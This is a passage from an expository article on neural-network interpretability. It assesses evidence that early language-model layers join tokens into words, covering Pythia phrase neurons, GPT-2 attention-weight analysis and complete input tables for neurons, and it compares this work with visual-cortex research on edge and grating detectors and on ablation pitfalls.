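| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| "prime factors" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "credit card" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "living room" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

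A threshold of 5 on the neurons' summed activations picks out "social security", though no threshold on a single neuron does. Summing works especially well for phrases because only one two-token phrase can end at any position. "Social security" and "prime factors" never end at the same position, so their activations can't add up to a false signal.

The sum can still fail when another phrase activates two of the three neurons. If each neuron fires at 3 on a random 1% of other phrases, about 30 phrases in 100,000 would score 6 or more. With six neurons, "social security" would score 12, and another phrase would have to activate at least four of the six to match it, which we would expect for only about 0.015 phrases in 100,000. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suspect that models use many more neurons for a phrase than a classifier needs to recognize it.

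Together, the three real neurons achieved near-perfect separation. This supports a much stronger claim about what they respond to than any single neuron does, although it covers only combinations that occurred in the sample.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared single neurons with random mixtures of neurons. Single neurons predicted the phrases better, which suggests that they are meaningful units rather than arbitrary directions. This is more encouraging than the result for BERT, where people found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. But the comparison used the same near misses, and Gurnee and colleagues call this an easy task.

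### A narrow test, but not a circular one

The phrase labels didn't depend on any interpretability method or on what researchers believed about neurons. A program can check whether a snippet ends with "social security" by matching strings, without running the network.

The near misses were well suited to ruling out a neuron that responds to "security" alone, and a neuron that joins tokens does have to depend on both. But they were too narrow a set of negatives to show that the neuron responds to this phrase and no other, so drawing that conclusion from them would have been a mistake. Gurnee and colleagues found the problem by running the neurons on more varied text, which required no new theory or tool. If the test had been circular, more data would only have produced the same agreement.

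A neuron could also pass the test by tracking the topic of the text, without joining the final pair of tokens. Each snippet contains 22 tokens before that pair, and text that leads up to "social security" probably mentions pensions more often than text that leads up to "social media". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that such contextual clues are likely. Researchers could check for this by placing the same phrase after unrelated text and seeing whether the neuron still fires.

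### What the weights predict

Gurnee and colleagues used a simplified model to predict a pattern in the weights, which they cite as further evidence that early neurons join tokens. The simplified model stores n features in two dimensions by spacing them evenly around a circle of radius α. Only one feature is present at a time. To detect a feature, a unit takes the dot product of the input and that feature's direction, adds a bias b, and replaces negative results with zero.

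The unit should output 1 for its own feature and 0 for the nearest neighbor on the circle, so α² + b = 1 and α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0. Solving these gives α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = 1 − α². With 4 features, α is 1 and b is 0. With 20 features, α is about 4.5 and b is about −19.4. When features are crowded, the unit therefore needs large weights to spread similar features apart and a strongly negative bias to cancel the response to neighbors.

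Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias in all seven Pythia models. The early layers differed greatly from the rest, in the direction the theoretical model predicts. This measurement doesn't involve reading text or naming neurons, so it can't share the errors that come from relying on top-activating examples.

However, the pattern isn't specific to detokenization. The derivation requires only that features are crowded together and never occur at the same time, so neurons that distinguish "die" in German from "die" in Dutch, or that recognize particular positions in a date, would fit it equally well. The simplified model also has as many units as features, whereas the hypothesis is that early layers have far fewer neurons than phrases. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this difference and accept that something other than crowding could explain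 the weights. I think the pattern is moderate evidence that early layers pack in many rare features, but very weak evidence about what those features are.

### From firing on a phrase to joining its tokens

The general label "joins tokens" fits neuron 70M.L1.N111 better than any particular phrase, because the neuron fires on combinations as different as "Prime factors", "International Coven" and "Schönhe". But the general label is also harder to refute, because almost any neuron that depends on the previous token will fire on some combination of tokens. Such a neuron might instead identify the language or help predict the next word. To show that early layers join tokens, researchers need evidence that these layers combine information from several tokens into one representation, and that later layers use that representation as a word.

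*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), which Gurnee co-wrote, hypothesizes that language models process text in four stages, the first of which is detokenization. Its main experiments delete or swap whole layers. These experiments can show where a network is fragile, but they can't isolate the joining of tokens because deleting a layer removes everything it does.

Three other studies examined the process more directly in the 32-layer Llama2-7B. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) used probes and decoded hidden states, translating the vector at a token position back into words. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson et al., 2024) relied on probes. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) mainly used activation patching, in which researchers copy one component's output from one run of the model into another and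 see how the result changes.

| Study | Method | Question about a word's last token | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Probe | Do its activations distinguish words from nonwords? | 89% accuracy, at layer 13 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Decoding | Does its vector resemble the whole word's? | Over 80% of artificially split words, at layer 15 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Decoding | Can the model repeat the word from this vector alone? | 64% of naturally split words, at layers 5–7 |
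| Feucht and colleagues | Probe | Can a probe still identify the earlier tokens? | Less well from around layer 10 |
| Busigin and Pinter | Patching | Which component carries information between tokens? | Mostly attention in layer 1 |

The layers differ because the methods measure different things. A vector can contain enough information to determine a word well before a decoder maps it to that word.

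Kaplan and colleagues made their nonwords by shuffling the tokens of real words, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. The probe might have detected only familiar token sequences, so they repeated the test on the second-to-last token of longer words, and accuracy fell to 61%. The drop is some evidence against that explanation, but one more token pairing is available at the last token than at the second-to-last, so familiarity could still explain some of the difference.

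The test in which the model repeats a word also has an alternative explanation. A vector that only listed the pieces "un", "h" and "appiness" might be enough for the model to write them out again. The results on misspelled words are better evidence. Kaplan and colleagues introduced typos into single-token words, which usually split them into several tokens. For about 40% of these, the last token's vector in the best layer was closer to the correctly spelled word than to anything else in the vocabulary. A list of the wrong pieces would be unlikely to produce this.

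Feucht and colleagues found that their probes became worse at identifying the earlier tokens of a name or long word from its last token, although they had expected the last token to carry that information. They suggest that this "erasure" is a trace of the model combining the tokens into a single unit. The result is evidence against the last token simply storing a list of the earlier ones, but the probes were linear, so they would miss information stored in a more complicated form. They also used erasure to search for other such units. The method missed many multi-token words, although the sequences it found looked plausible.

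Decoding or probing a vector doesn't show that the network uses the result, so Kaplan and colleagues removed the MLP outputs that their decoder matched to the whole word. These matches occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could decode fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs had little effect. The test is partly circular because they used the same decoder to choose which outputs to remove and to measure the effect.

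Their next experiment avoids that problem by measuring the model's answers. They split country names into two tokens and asked the model for the capitals. It answered 88% correctly. Accuracy fell to 74% when they removed random MLP outputs, and to 41% when they removed the outputs that the decoder matched to the country. Even if the decoder misdescribes these outputs, they matter for answering questions about the country.

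### What the 2026 patching study adds

Busigin and Pinter separated the roles of attention and the MLP by comparing words that share a token. They split words that are normally a single token in Llama2-7B into two pieces, then measured how closely the last piece's vector in layer 30 resembled the intact word's, where 1 is a perfect match. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48.

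The last token is the same in both words, so the difference has to come from the first token, through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of layer 1's attention at the last token from the successful word into the failed one. Over 6,409 such pairs, this moved the failed word's representation 53% of the way towards the successful word's. As a control, they tried a similar swap on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suited both cases, the swap closed about 6% of the gap for ordinary pairs and 51% for split words.

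They also used pairs with the same first token, such as "folder" ("fo" and "lder") and "food" ("fo" and "od"). For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the first token, and the MLP combines it with the second. All twelve models they tested split the work this way, although some spread it over as many as ten layers.

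Of the four studies, this one gives the best evidence that early layers join tokens, because Busigin and Pinter changed specific parts of the computation and predicted which change would matter. The evidence doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a neuron's top examples. Their standard of success is less independent, since it is the model's own vector for the intact word, and a split word could miss this target and still be fully usable. However, the score tracks the model's behavior. The split and intact words led to the same most likely next token in 78% of cases in the top fifth of scores, and in 24% in the bottom fifth.

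The study provides less evidence about individual neurons. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the MLP's output by different factors and found that the match with the intact word changed smoothly. They conclude that the MLP doesn't retrieve words in an all-or-nothing way. But they scaled the output after the neurons had fired. Even if a neuron switched on only for "folder", gradually weakening its output would probably weaken the match gradually. To look for a threshold, they would have to vary the signal that attention sends to the MLP.

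Their method also needs a single-token version of each word, so it can't assess phrases such as "social security" or words that the tokenizer always splits. Most of the evidence that early layers join tokens therefore comes from artificially split words, while the best-documented neurons respond to phrases made of whole words. The mechanism may well be the same in both cases, but these experiments don't test that.

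Researchers could test whether specific neurons join "fo" and "lder" into "folder" by finding layer 1 neurons that fire on "lder" after "fo" but not after other tokens, and setting their activations to zero. If these neurons join the tokens, the model's representation of the split word should stop resembling its representation of "folder", while zeroing other equally active neurons should have little effect. Researchers would probably need to zero the neurons in groups, because several polysemantic neurons may contribute. For "social security", they could measure whether the model becomes worse at predicting words that often follow the phrase, such as "number" or "benefits".

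## Can detokenization be verified from the weights or by listing every input?

Most of the evidence for detokenization depends on which text researchers chose. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 phrases, and Busigin and Pinter chose words they could split in two. Researchers can avoid this choice by deriving a component's behavior from its weights or by running it on every input it could receive. Both methods are possible near a language model's input, but they work for different components.

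### An attention score as a formula

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. They studied the first attention layer of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The layer has 12 attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own weights.

For each token, a head calculates a score for that token and for every earlier one. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average of information from those positions. A head that helps to join "sap" and "iens" into "sapiens" should therefore give "sap" a high score when the current token is "iens".

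GPT-2's input at position i is xᵢ = eᵢ + pᵢ, where eᵢ is a learned vector for the token (its embedding) and pᵢ is a learned vector for the position. The head multiplies xᵢ by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and xⱼ by another matrix W_K to get a key. The score is the dot product of the query and the key, which equals xᵢ M xⱼᵀ, where M = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

The model also applies LayerNorm before attention. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean from each entry, divides by the standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another learned number. Every step except the division is a fixed linear operation or adds a constant, so Kamoda and colleagues merge these steps into the head's matrices and biases without changing the model's output. The key's bias adds the same amount to every score in a row, and softmax depends only on differences between scores, so they drop this bias. The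 query's bias changes these differences because it adds c·xⱼ to each score, where c is a fixed vector for each head.

If we replace each x with (e + p)/σ and multiply out, the score splits into six terms:

| Term | What it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| eᵢ M eⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) | The current token and the earlier token |
| pᵢ M pⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) | The two positions |
| pᵢ M eⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) | The current position and the earlier token |
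| eᵢ M pⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) | The current token and the earlier position |
| c·eⱼ / σⱼ | The earlier token alone |
| c·pⱼ / σⱼ | The earlier position alone |

The separation is imperfect because σ depends on both the token and its position. But σ depends mostly on the token, because the position vectors have nearly the same variance everywhere except at the first and last positions, and almost no covariance with the token embeddings.

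Only the first term could match word fragments. In a toy version, embeddings are two-dimensional and every σ is 1. The current token, "iens", has embedding (0, 1). One head has a matrix M with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Multiplying the embedding of "iens" by M gives (2, 0), so the score is twice the first coordinate of the earlier token's embedding. A second head has the identity matrix, which leaves the embedding of "iens" unchanged.

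| Earlier token | Embedding | Score in the first head | Score in the second head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sap" | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| "Al" | (0.8, 0.3) | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| "the" | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 0.5 |
| "iens" | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The first head matches "iens" with tokens that can come before it, and the second matches "iens" with itself. GPT-2 has heads of both kinds.

### Which tokens the heads match

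Kamoda and colleagues calculated the token-to-token term between "iens" and each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. In head 7, "_sap" scored highest (the underscore marks a space before the word) and "Al" came second, which gives "sapiens" and "Aliens". In head 4, "_sap" also scored highest for "iens", and "Liber" scored highest for "tarian". In head 3, "Tok" scored highest for "yo".

These examples were hand-picked, but chance is a poor explanation for them. A random ranking would put a particular token first once in 50,257 attempts on average. With 12 heads to search, this would happen for about one word in 4,200, so finding a handful of coincidences would have required trying thousands of words.

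They also tested the heads on the whole vocabulary. For each possible current token, they compared a head's scores with how often each other token comes directly before it in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They measured agreement by the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the probability that a token drawn from those that come before the current one scores higher than a token drawn at random, so 0.5 is chance. The average AUC was 0.88 for head 7, 0.40 for head 1, and between 0.29 and 0.81 for the other ten heads.

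The word-pair counts are an outside reference because a program obtained them by counting neighboring tokens, without running GPT-2 or using any interpretability method. The scores came from the weights alone, so the counts and scores can't share errors that come from top-activating examples or feature visualization.

The counts are less specific to detokenization than they may seem. Most neighboring tokens in English text are separate words that don't form a single term, such as "of the". A high AUC shows that a head favors common predecessors, of which word fragments are only one kind. Head 4, which supplied "sapiens" and "Libertarian", had an AUC of only 0.69.

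A head could also get a high AUC without matching pairs, by giving high scores to common tokens whatever the current token was. Common tokens come before almost everything, so its scores would still agree with the counts. To check for this, researchers could compare the counts for each current token with the scores calculated for a different, randomly chosen one. If head 7's AUC fell from 0.88 to about 0.5, the agreement would have to come from the pairing, but if the AUC fell only to 0.8, most of the agreement would come from frequency.

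The AUC leaves out the term for the earlier token alone, which has a large effect on the attention weights. In head 7, this term's rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68, so it favors rarer pieces such as "sap" over common tokens such as "the". Head 7 may therefore be better suited to joining fragments than its AUC suggests.

### Position, and a check against real text

A detokenizing head should also favor nearby tokens, because a matching fragment three paragraphs earlier is not useful. Two terms depend only on position. One rises steadily with the earlier token's position, and the other oscillates but is also high near the current token. Together they concentrate attention on the last few tokens.

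LayerNorm makes the first position in a text an exception. The score there is negative before normalization, but the position vector has an unusually large variance, so LayerNorm divides the score by a large number. If σ were ten times its usual size, for example, a score of −30 would become −3. The first token therefore gets much more attention than an analysis that left out LayerNorm would predict.

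Kamoda and colleagues compared the position terms with GPT-2's attention weights on real text when the current token was at position 500. Head 7 put most of its attention on the nearest tokens, much as the position terms predicted. Head 1 mostly attended to the current token itself, which the position terms had not predicted.

They attribute the difference to the token-to-token term, which in head 1 is highest when the two tokens are identical. This is plausible because that term ranges from about −47 to 127 in head 1, while the position scores vary by only about 40. GPT-2 divides each score by 8 before applying softmax, so an advantage of 100 multiplies a token's weight by e^12.5, or about 270,000.

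The formula is correct because its six terms add up to the exact score, apart from the constants that softmax ignores. But it would be a mistake to read two terms and assume that the other four don't matter. Anyone who explains a component by its most interpretable part risks making this mistake. Here, a comparison with real text was enough to reveal it.

The comparison tested only the preference for nearby tokens, not whether "iens" puts attention weight on "sap" in real sentences containing "sapiens". Researchers could measure that weight in such sentences, then replace "sap" with other tokens and see how far the weight falls.

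### Looking back is not joining

The analysis supports the fairly narrow claim that certain heads in GPT-2's first layer put weight on nearby tokens that often come before the current one. For the heads that score well, the weights give good evidence of where the layer gets its information.

Kamoda and colleagues' analysis of the matrix M does not show that the model writes a joined representation. M determines how much weight each earlier token gets, but two other matrices, which they did not examine, determine what the head copies from it. They did not analyze the MLP either, so their work can't verify the label of any neuron.

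Busigin and Pinter have direct evidence that correct attention isn't enough to rebuild a word from its tokens. For pairs such as "folder" and "food", both split after "fo", the second layer's attention output at the last token was nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.95 out of 1, but the model rebuilt "folder" and not "food".

They also found that, when the first pieces differed, almost all of attention's effect came from the content that heads copied from the first piece. Swapping the attention weights made little difference. The attention weights may still matter, because each short test sequence had very few positions for the head to attend to. But the result suggests that a weight-based account of joining has to cover what the heads copy.

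Joining tokens into words in GPT-2 probably also takes far more than one layer. Busigin and Pinter tested two larger versions, with 36 and 48 layers, by copying the whole vector at the last token from a successful word into a failed one. This closed only 2.3% of the gap between the words after two layers, and did not close 80% until the eighth. These results cast doubt on Kamoda and colleagues' suggestion that the first layer of their 12-layer model may capture the main mechanism because the model is so small. However, Busigin and Pinter did not test that model.

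Kamoda and colleagues also acknowledge that the weights of these heads don't show what switches detokenization off. A model should join "sap" and "iens", but it shouldn't join a word that is already complete to whatever comes before it.

The method also doesn't transfer directly to newer models. It can separate tokens from positions in GPT-2 because GPT-2 adds a learned vector p for each position to the token's embedding. Llama 2 and Pythia use rotary encoding, which introduces position inside the attention calculation, so they have no p to multiply out.

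### A complete table for a neuron

The second approach is to list every input. This works best for neurons in the first layer of Pythia, because their only input is the current token's embedding. Rotary encoding adds nothing to the MLP's input, and Pythia computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first-layer MLP doesn't receive attention's output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives the equations for GPT-2, in which attention's output is added to the layer's input before the MLP, and notes that Pythia uses the parallel design instead.

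Pythia-70M has a vocabulary of 50,304 entries (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*). Running each entry through the model once gives every value that a first-layer neuron can output. In their smaller search for top-activating examples, Gurnee and colleagues used 300 million tokens, about 6,000 times as many inputs, but these were still only a sample of possible text.

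A complete table of a neuron's responses settles which inputs it fires on and which it does not. Experiments on curve detectors could never settle this, because nobody can test every image. If the table shows that a neuron fires only on digits and three German suffixes, we know that nothing else in any text will activate it.

We can also use the table to compute an exact score for any label that we can define without the network. Suppose a neuron fires on 400 tokens, and 360 of them contain a digit. If 900 tokens in the vocabulary contain a digit, the label "contains a digit" covers 90% of the tokens that fire the neuron, but only 40% of the tokens that contain a digit fire it. These figures have no sampling error. We could compare "contains a digit" with a narrower label, such as "is a year", on the same 50,304 rows.

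However, a table gives each token one row, no matter how common the token is in text. Suppose a neuron fires on "the" and on 499 rare tokens. If "the" makes up 5% of text and each rare token makes up one in a million, "the" causes about 99% of the neuron's firings, though it is only one of the 500 entries. Summarizing the table as "fires on rare tokens" would miss nearly everything the neuron does in practice. Researchers therefore need to report each token's frequency as well as the neuron's response to it.

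Researchers have more often recorded activations on text. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) uses this method to find neurons that detect particular tokens, and reports that a substantial share of neurons in the lower half of the largest models respond to as few as one to five tokens. The method can't cover tokens that didn't occur in the text, or contexts in which the same token would have had a different effect.

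The condition that the neuron reads only the token is easy to overlook. In Llama models, the MLP reads the vector after attention has written to it, so its neurons can also respond to earlier tokens, and a table with one row per token would be incomplete. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) treats the first MLP layer of Llama3-8B as an "effective embedding", on the grounds that the model brings in position only in its attention layers. This approximation is useful for short arithmetic prompts.

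However, Pythia's first-layer neurons can't join tokens because they receive no information about the previous token. Gurnee and colleagues looked for phrase neurons in later layers, where this simple kind of listing no longer works.

### How quickly the list grows

In GPT-2, even a first-layer neuron's response can depend on earlier tokens. The model's 50,257 tokens form about 2.5 billion two-token contexts, a manageable number that is smaller than the 10 billion tokens from which Gurnee and colleagues took their larger set of examples. One neuron's responses to all the two-token contexts would fill about 5 gigabytes at two bytes each.

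There are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token contexts. A computer that could list every two-token context in an hour would take nearly six years to list every three-token context. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so listing every input is impossible in practice.

A list of pairs would still be valuable. For the Pythia neuron that fires on "prime factors" and "International Coven", the list would give the neuron's response to every two-token text instead of a few top-activating examples. It would include "factors" after every possible token, which would show whether the neuron depends on the combination.

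But a complete list of pairs covers only texts that are two tokens long, and a head's attention weights have to add up to 1 over the whole text. Suppose the scaled score of "sap" is 3 higher than that of every other token. In a two-token text, "sap" gets 95% of the attention. With 100 other tokens, it gets only 17%. A neuron that fires only when "sap" gets at least half of the attention would fire in the first case but not the second. The preference for nearby tokens reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

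In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found real examples of such effects in GPT-2's first layer. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention head, then used the head's weights to find the pairs of tokens that activate each learned direction. One direction responded to "If" followed later by "then". Another seemed to respond to "://" followed by "com", as in a web address, but the response was weaker when "twitter" appeared elsewhere in the text, because it drew attention away from "://".

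A table of pairs would list "://" with "com" and "twitter" with "com", but it would have no row with all three, so it would miss that the direction responds fully only when "twitter" is absent. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule and estimate that over a quarter of the first-layer features have one. To check that the extra token causes the drop, they added one to four copies of a distracting token to the start of real texts, and the response fell further with each copy. They also found a direction whose activation tended to be higher when "games" appeared several times, which a list of pairs can't reveal either.

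These results depend partly on another interpretability method. In the first layer, the input side of each rule consists of actual tokens, but a sparse autoencoder chose the directions on the output side. Friedman and colleagues tested how well the pair rules predict a direction's activity on the 100 texts that activated it most and 100 that didn't activate it at all. The test left out weak and moderate activations, where a rule is most likely to fail. The evidence for the absence rules is stronger, because adding a token to a text is a direct experiment.

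The weights can help when there are too many inputs to list. In the first layer, the attention score between two tokens at given positions doesn't depend on the rest of the text, and neither does the content that a head would copy from each token. Researchers can therefore use these scores and contents to calculate the layer's response to any one long text. It is harder to describe the layer's response to all long texts at once.

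A bound can prove some negative claims without listing every input. Suppose, ignoring LayerNorm, that the current token contributes −2 to a neuron's input, and that a single head copies information that contributes between −1 and 1.5, depending on the source token. The head outputs a weighted average, so its total contribution can't exceed 1.5. The neuron's input is then at most −0.5, and the neuron stays inactive whatever text comes before. With 12 heads and LayerNorm, the bound would be looser, and for many neurons it would probably be too loose to prove anything. Where it succeeded, it would cover every context up to 1,024 tokens.

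### Reading the weights of later neurons

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) use weights to study neurons whose inputs can't all be listed, in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They multiply a neuron's weight vector by the model's vocabulary matrix, which gives one number for every token. For most neurons, these numbers don't point to any single topic. Their method, ROTATE, turns the vector slightly until a few tokens stand out much more than the rest, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then hides those tokens and repeats the search, 50 times in all. Each resulting direction, or "channel", is supposed to represent one thing that the neuron responds to or promotes.

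For a first-layer neuron in Pythia, multiplying its input weights by the token embeddings would give a table of its exact responses to every token, apart from LayerNorm and the activation function. Avrahamy and colleagues' earliest main test is in layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B. By that point, four layers of attention and MLPs have added to a neuron's input, so the token embeddings account for only part of it.

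To test a channel, Avrahamy and colleagues asked a language model to write 40 texts that fit its description and 40 that did not, then checked whether the first group activated the neuron significantly more. In layer 4 of Gemma, 46% of channels passed, compared with 17% for random ones and 34% for the better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders. In layer 18, 47% passed. In the middle and later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, 58% to 71% passed. Avrahamy and colleagues suggest that early neurons may be harder to separate into parts, but the two Gemma results hardly differ, so Llama's higher pass rates may have more to do with the model than with depth.

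Testing the descriptions on newly written texts is better than checking whether they fit the examples that produced them. But only the search for channels uses no data. To describe each channel, a language model saw the channel's top 50 tokens and its top-activating examples from 2 million tokens of text, and relying on such examples is a familiar source of error. Repeating the test with descriptions based on the tokens alone would show how much of the 46% depends on the examples.

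## Do verified responses settle what a unit is for?

Even if researchers knew how a unit responds to every possible input, they would still have to find out what the rest of the network does with the unit's output. Neuroscientists faced this problem decades ago with cells in the visual cortex.

### Bars, gratings and the choice of stimulus

In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They showed the cats circular spots of light and dark, but the neurons stayed silent. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they had been recording from one cell for several hours when they inserted a slide with a black dot into the instrument that projected images into the cat's eye, and the cell suddenly fired rapidly. It was responding to the shadow of the slide's edge, not to the dot.

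Hubel and Wiesel later found that cells responded much better to bars and edges than to spots. According to *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987), researchers then generally assumed that these cells detect the boundaries of objects.

Other researchers used gratings, which are striped patterns whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. In *Spatial Frequency Selectivity of Cells in Macaque Visual Cortex*, De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982) measured how sensitive many monkey cells were to gratings of different spatial frequencies (the number of stripes per degree of the visual field). They described each cell by the frequency it was most sensitive to and by how wide a range it covered. In 1980 the same researchers had compared gratings and bars directly, and found that cells were more selective for a grating's frequency than for a bar's width. On this view,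 the cells are filters for spatial frequency rather than bar detectors.

One filter can support both labels. For example, we can test a row of five weights, (1, −2, 2, −2, 1), with bright bars on a black background and with gratings. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 in both cases, and the table gives the filter's largest response to each stimulus across positions.

| Stimulus | Best response |
| --- | --- |
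| Bar 1 pixel wide | 2 |
| Bar 2 pixels wide | 1 |
| Bar 3 pixels wide | 1 |
| Grating that repeats every 2 pixels | 4 |
| Grating that repeats every 3 pixels | 1.5 |
| Grating that repeats every 4 pixels | 0 |

Someone who tested the filter only with bars would find that it responds most strongly to thin ones but also responds to wider ones, and might call it a thin-bar detector. Someone who tested it only with gratings would find a response twice as strong, which disappears when the stripes are twice as wide, and might call it a frequency filter. Both would have measured correctly, and the five weights predict every number in the table.

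Many real cells seem to work roughly like this. Simple cells are the cortical cells whose responses are easiest to predict from a map of where light excites or inhibits them. *Spatial Summation in the Receptive Fields of Simple Cells* reports that, in experiments with gratings, only a minority of simple cells departed significantly from adding up their inputs with fixed weights. The two camps had little reason to disagree about which inputs make the other cells fire, but they disagreed about which description was more useful and what the cortex does with the response.

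As with drawn curves, people have to choose which bars and gratings to show. Olshausen's lecture slides on the primary visual cortex list "biased stimuli" among five problems with the accepted view of it. The slides give bars, spots and gratings as the usual simple stimuli, and none of these resembles the gradual shading on a rounded object. According to *Qualitative shape from shading*, the same cells can also be thought of as detectors of luminance curvature, which is a third label for the same responses. Such detectors respond best where a bright region lies between darker ones, or a dark region between brighter ones.

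### A network trained without edges

Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski built a network in which the usual label would have misdescribed what the units were for. It had 122 input units modeled on cells that compare a small spot with its surroundings, 27 hidden units and 24 output units. They generated 2,000 images of smoothly curved matte surfaces under light from different directions. The images contained no sharp boundaries, so the network could use only shading. They trained it to output how strongly each surface curved and in which direction it curved most. After about 40,000 training examples, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the right answers.

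In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) found that most of the hidden units developed elongated regions of positive and negative weights, much like those of simple cells. The resemblance surprised them because researchers commonly believed that simple cells detected edges or bars, and had never associated them with shading. A bar of light at the right angle would activate many of these hidden units, although the network's task did not involve detecting bars.

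Sejnowski and Lehky looked at the hidden units' outgoing weights to work out what the units contributed. Some units had weights that depended on the direction of greatest curvature. Others had weights that separated convex surfaces from concave ones, and a few distinguished the larger curvature at a point from the smaller. The same three types appeared in repeated training runs from different random starting weights. They named a unit's outgoing connections its projective field, by analogy with the receptive field, which describes the inputs that drive the unit.

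The output units are an even clearer example, because Sejnowski and Lehky had assigned their function. When they tested these units with bars, the units responded most strongly to particular orientations and less to bars that were too long, as some cells in the visual cortex do. A researcher who had only those recordings might well have concluded that the units detect short bars.

The model doesn't show that real cortical cells compute shape from shading, and Sejnowski and Lehky offered that only as an alternative interpretation. The model's outgoing weights were also unusually easy to interpret, because every hidden unit connected directly to outputs with an assigned meaning. The later units that receive input from InceptionV1's curve detectors have no assigned meaning, and researchers named many of them from visualizations.

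### The argument from outgoing connections

The lesson of the shading network doesn't depend on vision. For any network without feedback, the argument runs as follows:

1. A unit's responses depend only on its own weights and on the layers before it.
2. What the network uses the unit for depends on the layers after it.
3. Two networks can be identical up to and including the unit and differ after it.
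4. Therefore, a complete and correct record of the unit's responses is compatible with more than one use.

The toy edge filter gives 0, 3, 3, 0 across a sharp boundary and 0, 1.5, 3, 1.5 across a ramp. In one network, a later unit adds the four values and gets 6 in both cases, so it measures the total change in brightness, regardless of sharpness. In another network, a later unit weights the four values by −1, 1, 1 and −1 and gets 6 for the boundary and 3 for the ramp, so with a bias of −4 it fires only for the boundary. The filter is the same in both networks, but only the second network uses it to find edges.

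The argument is valid, but it leaves open how often trained networks differ in this way. Training may favor certain uses for a given response, and the response would then be decent evidence of use, though not conclusive. The shading network is a real trained example, but it had no edges to detect. A network trained on ordinary photographs can benefit from both edges and shading, so a filter there could easily serve both, and a label that mentioned only edges would be incomplete rather than wrong.

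Someone can defend the label "edge detector" by saying it was only meant to describe what a unit responds to. Experiments with suitable inputs are enough to test that claim, and nothing about later layers could refute it. But the label then can't be the right answer in a test of a method that describes how later layers use a unit, and it can't support an explanation in which the network recognizes a dog by first finding its outline. The case for InceptionV1's curve detectors included an argument about how later layers use them, so at least in that case the researchers meant more than a claim about responses.

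### What ablation adds, and how it can mislead

Outgoing weights show where a unit's output can have an effect, and ablation tests whether it does.

The size of the change alone does not show what a unit is for. Removing the toy filter would silence the later unit in both networks above, so the experiment would show only that the later unit depends on the filter. A better experiment would compare the damage on different inputs. If accuracy fell on images with sharp outlines but not on images with smooth shading, that would be evidence that the network uses the filter to find edges.

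An ablation can also show no effect even when the unit matters. Suppose two units each output 1 whenever an edge is present, and a later unit fires if their sum is at least 1. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both stops the later unit from firing. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither has a role. The French neuron in the larger Pythia model may be such a case.

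Networks can also compensate for an ablation while they are running. Suppose units A and B both output 3, and a normalization step divides each by their total, so that later layers receive 0.5 from each. If researchers set A to zero, B's normalized value rises to 1. A later unit that adds the two normalized values gets 1 both before and after the ablation, even though A originally supplied half of that total.

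The opposite error occurs when the replacement is a value the unit never outputs. If a unit always outputs between 5 and 6, later layers may have biases that cancel the constant part. Fixing the unit at zero removes that constant and can disrupt everything downstream, even though the unit carried information only in its variation between 5 and 6. Fixing it at its average, 5.5, is better. But if a unit outputs only 0 or 10, its average of 5 is also a value it never outputs.

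Researchers have also changed units during training, which gives the network time to adapt. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) studied class selectivity, which measures how much a unit's response differs between categories such as cats and trucks. Many researchers had used this measure to identify important units. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized class selectivity.

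Reducing selectivity made a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet over 2% more accurate. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it nearly to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every model and dataset tested.

Networks penalized for class selectivity learned to do the task without selective units, so a response property that looks important to a researcher can be unnecessary. But a network trained without that penalty may still depend on its selective units. The result also bears only indirectly on early layers, because an edge filter responds to cats and trucks alike and would have low class selectivity whatever later layers do with its output.

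### The quote-closing circuit

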